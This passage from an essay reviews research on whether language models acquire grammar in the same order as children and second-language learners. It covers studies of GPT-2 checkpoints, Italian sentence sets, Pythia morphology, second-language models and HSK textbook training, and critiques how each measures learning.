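Critics also sometimes ask too much of the theory. It expects learners to take different routes within each stage, so differences between learners don't refute it. Peker and Toprak-Çelen stress these differences and note that many studies of the theory are small. In one of the studies they describe, two of three learners of Chinese followed the predicted order. The third is stronger evidence against a claim about every learner, provided the recordings contained enough opportunities to use both structures.

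To clearly refute the theory, a study would have to use structures, stages and a criterion that both sides had accepted beforehand. It would also have to find a learner who uses a fifth-stage structure productively, with many different words, but repeatedly fails to produce a third-stage structure where one is required. Such a learner could exist, so the theory is testable in principle. The Swedish study shows that the theory can also yield risky predictions that prove correct.

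## Do language models follow the same order as human language learners?

Researchers can save a language model every hundred training steps and test each saved version on thousands of sentences, whereas linguists have to infer a child's progress from occasional recordings. Several groups have used these saved versions to check whether models learn grammar in the same order as children. If they do, the order can't depend entirely on having a human brain or a human childhood.

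*Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?* (2022) proposed a way to interpret a model's progress through training in terms of language acquisition. In *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King then compared models directly with records of children's speech. They cite Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022) as earlier evidence that networks use features such as a word's concreteness and part of speech when they learn.

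### 48 models and 54 children

Evanson and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 network on Wikipedia text 48 times, each time with a different random seed. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 probes. A probe consists of hundreds or thousands of sentence pairs, and the model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

All 48 models ended above chance on 64 of the probes. The researchers ranked these probes by how many steps each model took to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. The rankings had an average correlation of .743 between models, higher than in any of 1,000 random shufflings. Liu and colleagues tested only one run of each model and found correlations of about .50 to .53 under relative thresholds. If runs that differ only in their seed reach about .74, some of the disagreement between different models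 is probably random variation. The two studies used different tasks, though, so this comparison is rough.

The data on children came from the growing-trees study by Friedmann and colleagues, which recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months. The recordings averaged 151 utterances, and a child counted as having learned a structure if it occurred in the recording. Only three of the structures had a good match among the probes, one from each stage:

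| Stage | What the children said | What the models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple sentences, like "The boy sang" | Subject-verb agreement in simple sentences |
| 2 | Questions, like "What sound does a cow make?" | Subject-verb agreement in questions |
| 3 | Relative clauses, like "The boy that I saw sang" | Subject-verb agreement across a relative clause |

For this comparison, a model counted as having learned a probe once its accuracy passed 55%, and 46 of the 48 models learned the three probes in the children's order. Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10³⁵, treating each model as an independent draw from the six possible orders. But the models are copies of one network trained on the same text, and they tend to share an order, so if one matches the children, most of the others will too. A shared order unrelated to the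 children's would still match it one time in six.

### What the probes measured

The match depends on the pass mark. The 90% measure counts a probe as learned once a model reaches 90% of its final accuracy on it. By this measure, agreement in simple sentences was among the last probes the models learned, while a probe on long-distance questions, which should be much harder, was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suggest that noise can push a poorly learned probe over its threshold early. Some probes may cross it even without noise. If a model ends at 55% accuracy, the threshold is 49.5%, which is worse than guessing, so the probe counts as learned before the model has learned anything. A probe that ends at 95% has to reach 85.5%. The same flaw may have raised the correlation of .743, because probes that every model learned badly would come early in every ranking.

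A model can also choose the right verb without knowing the grammar. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both "cat" and the nearer noun, "lady", are singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets it right. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", that shortcut wrongly gives "are". When tested only on sentences of the second kind, the models never rose above chance on the third-stage structure and barely reached chance on the second-stage one. A model that got 95% of the easier sentences right and 25% of the harder ones would average 60%, enough to pass the 55% mark.

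Evanson and colleagues conclude that their models learned real syntax only for the first two stages, and even that seems generous for the second. GPT-2 large, which OpenAI trained on far more text, scored above 75% on the harder sentences, so a bigger model can learn these structures. But the researchers tested only the finished model, so we don't know in what order it learned them.

### In sequence or in parallel

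Evanson and colleagues also distinguish two ways of learning in order. In sequential learning, a harder skill doesn't begin to improve until the learner has mastered the easier ones. In parallel learning, all the skills improve from the start, but at different speeds. Take invented scores for an easy skill and two possible histories of a harder one:

| Training steps | Easy skill | Harder skill, sequential | Harder skill, parallel |
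|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 58% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 65% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The harder skill reaches 80% at the same step in both histories, so a researcher can't tell the histories apart by emergence times and has to look at the whole curve.

The GPT-2 models learned the probed skills in parallel. Evanson and colleagues divided the probes into early, middle and late groups, which improved at different rates, but 95% of the probes were improving within the first 300 steps. This is evidence against stages in which a model must master one skill, such as simple agreement, before it can begin on another, such as relative clauses. It doesn't exclude a looser dependency, in which a little progress on one skill allows a little progress on the next. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning which words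 are common, since the models at first favoured plural verbs whether or not they were correct.

### Italian sentences from easy to hard

Three structures are too few to compare two orders properly. In *Acquisition in Babies and Machines*, Rossi, Formichi and colleagues (2025) built a larger set, ATTracTSS, with 8,900 Italian sentences of 17 types, from commands such as "Corri!" ("Run!") to relative clauses. They used it to compare the growing-trees account with a rival, the Neo-Emergentist approach, in which children begin with broad grammatical categories and gradually divide them. Under the rival account, some questions should appear as early as simple statements.

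The researchers measured how unpredictable each sentence was to four Italian models, expecting structures from later stages to be less predictable. Average unpredictability rose from stage to stage in all four models. After the researchers adjusted for sentence length, the three growing-trees stages helped to explain the models' probabilities, but the two Neo-Emergentist stages did not.

The adjusted results don't always follow the children's order, however. For NeTS-3M, a small model trained only on speech to children, the difference was 6.71 between stages one and two, 2.80 between two and three, and 3.91 between one and three. Since 2.80 and 3.91 add up to 6.71, stage three must lie between the other two. The same reasoning puts stage one in the middle for Minerva, a model with 7 billion parameters. The other two models have the stages in the children's order, but the difference between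 stages two and three isn't statistically significant.

Rossi and colleagues followed only NeTS-3M through training. Higher numbers mean that the model found the sentences less predictable:

| Passes through the training text | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 42.1 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| 10 | 40.7 | 61.1 | 62.3 |

The model improved on all three stages together, with the largest gain on the third (18%, compared with 13% on the first). This resembles the parallel learning in GPT-2 and differs from the growing-trees account of children, in which a whole layer of grammar becomes available in a burst.

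It is also unclear how well these numbers measure knowledge of grammar. All the sentences are grammatical, so the test can't show whether a model would prefer them to ungrammatical ones. Children learn questions with "why" late, but these questions were among the most predictable sentences for every model. Simple sentences with an object were harder than expected. Rossi and colleagues conclude that small models only partly reflect the children's stages.

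### Word forms and word meanings

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (October 2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues tested much larger models, including Pythia and OLMo 3. They gave checkpoints of each model the start of a sentence, such as "I love", and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs", where "book" would be correct. In Pythia, the average preference for the right form began to grow before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. By then, the right form was roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

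To find out when the models learned meanings, the researchers compared each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) with its final version. In Pythia, the similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off only after 100 billion. The researchers conclude that models become competent in word forms before meaning.

That conclusion compares two different measures. The first tests what the model prefers, but the second only shows when the embeddings stop changing, which may be long after the model can use the word correctly. Embeddings could keep moving after the relationships between words have settled, just as rotating a map changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns. A fairer comparison would give the same checkpoints a test of meaning. The word-form test also has only 32 prompts, and OLMo 3 has no public checkpoints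 from the period when Pythia's preferences began to form.

By contrast, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) found that in models trained on speech to children, knowledge of verb meanings developed well ahead of grammar. In models trained on written text, the two developed more closely together, and a model trained on other conversations fell in between. According to the paper, these results depend on how it measured grammar. Whether form or meaning comes first therefore seems to depend on both the training text and the test.

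Shirin Abkenar and colleagues did not compare the models with human learners, but their prompts include plurals and third-person "-s", which the morpheme studies also covered. The two smallest Pythia models failed to learn the "-s" in "He sees you", an ending that people also master late. The researchers think "Does he see you?" may be more common in the training text, which could explain the failure. One prompt is also too little to establish a parallel. Larger models did not always do better. After "Smiles indicate", the Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters preferred "happiness" to "happy", but the one with 6.9 billion did not.

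### Learning English after another language

A model's first language affects how well it learns a second. An early study, *Acquisition of Inflectional Morphology in Artificial Neural Networks With Prior Knowledge* (2019), trained networks to inflect words in one language and then in another. The second language was easier to learn when it was closely related to the first, and harder when one used suffixes and the other used prefixes.

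Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese, and then on English sentences paired with translations. They tested the models' English on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%:

| First language | Final English score | Gain from learning the first language |
|---|---|---|
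| French | 58.0% | 5.3 points |
| German | 61.1% | 5.2 points |
| Russian | 52.8% | 0.7 points |
| Japanese | 56.2% | 1.5 points |

As first languages, French and German helped with English much more than Russian and Japanese did, which broadly matches how hard people find it to move between these languages and English. The first language helped more with word forms and sentence structure than with meaning. It could also do harm, as with irregular forms, which a learner can't predict from another language.

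Earlier studies had suggested that models learn low-level skills such as word forms first, but Oba and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Scores on several kinds of word form rose sharply only towards the end of 100 passes through the English text. The overall scores stayed close to chance, so this is weak evidence about order. Oba and colleagues reply that some of the finer tests gave scores of 0 or 100, so the models weren't simply guessing. But a model can get such scores by always preferring one kind of sentence, without having learned the rule.

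### Why a textbook order is not a natural order

The HSK is the most widely used test of Chinese for foreign learners. In *HSKBenchmark* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues took three 7-billion-parameter models that already knew some Chinese and trained them on 79 textbooks, from level 3 of the test to level 6, with writing exercises at each level. After each level, the models wrote compositions on 30 exam topics, and another model, trained on learners' marked compositions, graded them. Llama 2's average rose from 70.0 before the training to 75.8, 78.7, 80.7 and 81.8 after the four levels. Mistral also improved at every level, while Chinese-Alpaca lost points at the first and last levels but finished well above its starting score.

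This looks like a learner moving through stages, but the models' grammar mostly followed whatever they had just studied. These are the shares of grammar items from each level in Mistral's compositions:

| After training on | Level 4 items | Level 5 items | Level 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 18.0% | 16.4% | 11.9% |
| Level 4 | 23.9% | 15.8% | 11.4% |
| Level 5 | 19.8% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Level 6 | 19.8% | 14.4% | 14.2% |

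Each level's share was highest immediately after the model had trained on that level. The shares for levels 4 and 5 then fell again.

Training in textbook order can't show that the order is natural, because a learner with no natural order would produce the same result. Suppose a researcher teaches two structures, A and B, to a learner who needs A before B and to one who can learn them in any order:

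| Order of teaching | Learner who needs A first | Learner with no fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Learns A, then B | Learns A, then B |
| B, then A | Fails at B, then learns A | Learns B, then A |
| Both together | Learns A, then B | May learn either first |

The learners differ only in the last two rows, so Pienemann's lessons for children who weren't ready are more informative about natural order than any course that follows the textbook.

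Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained models on all the levels mixed together. These models scored higher than the textbook-order models in the early stages and lower in the later ones, which the researchers take as support for Krashen's input hypothesis. But they report only overall scores for the mixed version, not which grammar the models learned first. The textbook order may also have scored higher in the later stages because it ends with the most advanced books. Teaching the levels in reverse would help test both ideas.

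Results from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on at most 10 or 100 million words, give less support to teaching in order. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that entrants sorted their training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, but that these hand-chosen orders brought no consistent improvement. Methods that chose the order based on the model's own progress had a larger effect, though they may not resemble anything a child does.

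Researchers can still learn something by imposing different orders on a learner and testing which one helps. In *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*, Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026) released a complete set of grammar rules in stages to a statistical learner (not a neural language model), which estimated how often each rule applies in speech to children. The learner scored an average of 80.6 out of 100 for recovering sentence structure with the growing-trees order, 79.5 with a rival order that began with discourse words such as interjections, and 80.0 with all the rules available from the start. The rival order held back most of the verb-phrase rules until last, and the learner improved most when it got them. The result slightly favours the growing-trees order for this kind of learner, but it doesn't show that children follow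 that order.

### The missing test of Processability Theory

A limited search of preprints found no study that tests Processability Theory or the Teachability Hypothesis directly on a language model. In one fairly simple test, researchers could have checkpoints write thousands of questions and count those like "Where they drink coffee?" (stage three) and "Where do they drink coffee?" (stage five). If the stage-three form became common despite being rare in the training text, and the stage-five form later replaced it, that would be a striking parallel with people. Because early checkpoints make all sorts of errors, the researchers would also have to show that the stage-three form was much more common than other wrong word orders.

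Researchers could test the Teachability Hypothesis by taking a checkpoint that produces second-stage structures, fine-tuning it on fourth-stage ones, and checking whether it can produce a third-stage structure where one is required. They could repeat this with dozens of seeds, whereas Zhang and Lantolf studied four students.

Whether or not a language model follows Pienemann's order, the result would not settle whether his theory is right about people. A transformer has all its layers from the first training step and applies them to every token, so there is no obvious reason for it to acquire his procedures in order. If a model skipped a stage, it would show that learning from text doesn't require the sequence, but people might still need it because of how they produce speech.

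### Comparing the accounts

The accounts of people and models differ in what they claim and in how researchers test them:

| | Natural order studies | Processability Theory | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the order | Probably a mixture of frequency, sound, meaning and regularity | The order in which the language processor builds a sentence | Probably frequency, the strength of patterns and the way gradient descent learns them |
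| When a form counts as learned | At 90% accuracy, or by rank in accuracy | At its first productive use | At a chosen score, or a share of the final score |
| What researchers record | Mostly speech | Mostly speech | Mostly the probabilities of sentences |
| Whether teaching can change the order | No, according to Krashen | No | Probably, for at least some skills |
| Effect of an earlier language | Changes the place of some forms | Can't help a learner skip a stage | Helps with some structures and hinders others |

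Frequency is the most obvious reason that children and models might learn in the same order. Simple sentences are more common than relative clauses in both speech and Wikipedia, so children and models could learn simple sentences first without sharing any stages. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate frequency from complexity. Researchers could separate the two by training models on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences, which nobody could do with children. If models still learned simple sentences first, frequency would be a poor explanation for the order.

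Counting first use can also make rare structures seem to be learned later than they are. If a child uses a structure in 1% of utterances, a recording of 151 utterances has a 78% chance of containing it. If the child uses it in 0.2%, the chance is only 26%, even if the child can produce it well. A model can write a million sentences, so almost any structure it can produce will appear at least three times. The emergence criterion therefore works for models only if researchers limit the size of the sample.

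Assigning a higher probability to the correct one of two sentences is much easier than producing a correct sentence. A model may rate "Where do they drink coffee?" as more probable than an ungrammatical version long before it would write such a question. Bazin and colleagues cite the objection that people can judge a single sentence without seeing a wrong version beside it, so the usual tests hold models to a lower standard. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, found that simple baseline models could readily match language models trained on child-sized amounts of text. They also argue that benchmarks built from sentence templates lack variety. A good score on such a test, at any point in training, may therefore require very little knowledge of grammar.

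Another difference, which Bazin and colleagues point out, is that BabyLM models are often trained on the same text up to ten times, while a child hears each conversation once. A model's tenth pass has no clear equivalent in childhood, so it is hard to match points in training to ages. Researchers can compare the order in which models and children learn two structures without matching ages, but only if repetition doesn't help with one structure more than the other.

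The evidence from models doesn't suggest a general rule against skipping stages, but it doesn't include a clear case of a skipped stage either. BERT didn't clearly skip a stage on its alternative route to grammar. Different models seem to learn some skills in opposite orders, such as multiplication and comparing fractions, but those skills aren't part of the human sequences.

Models and people may differ most in how they use prior learning. German speakers learning Swedish at first fail to use the verb-second order that the two languages share. A model that has learned German starts on Swedish with its German parameters intact. Oba and colleagues' results suggest that the model would benefit from the similarity, but they tested only English as a second language and compared probabilities, so their results don't show what a model would write. An experiment with German and Swedish could show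 whether the model puts the verb second from the start or first makes the same error as people.
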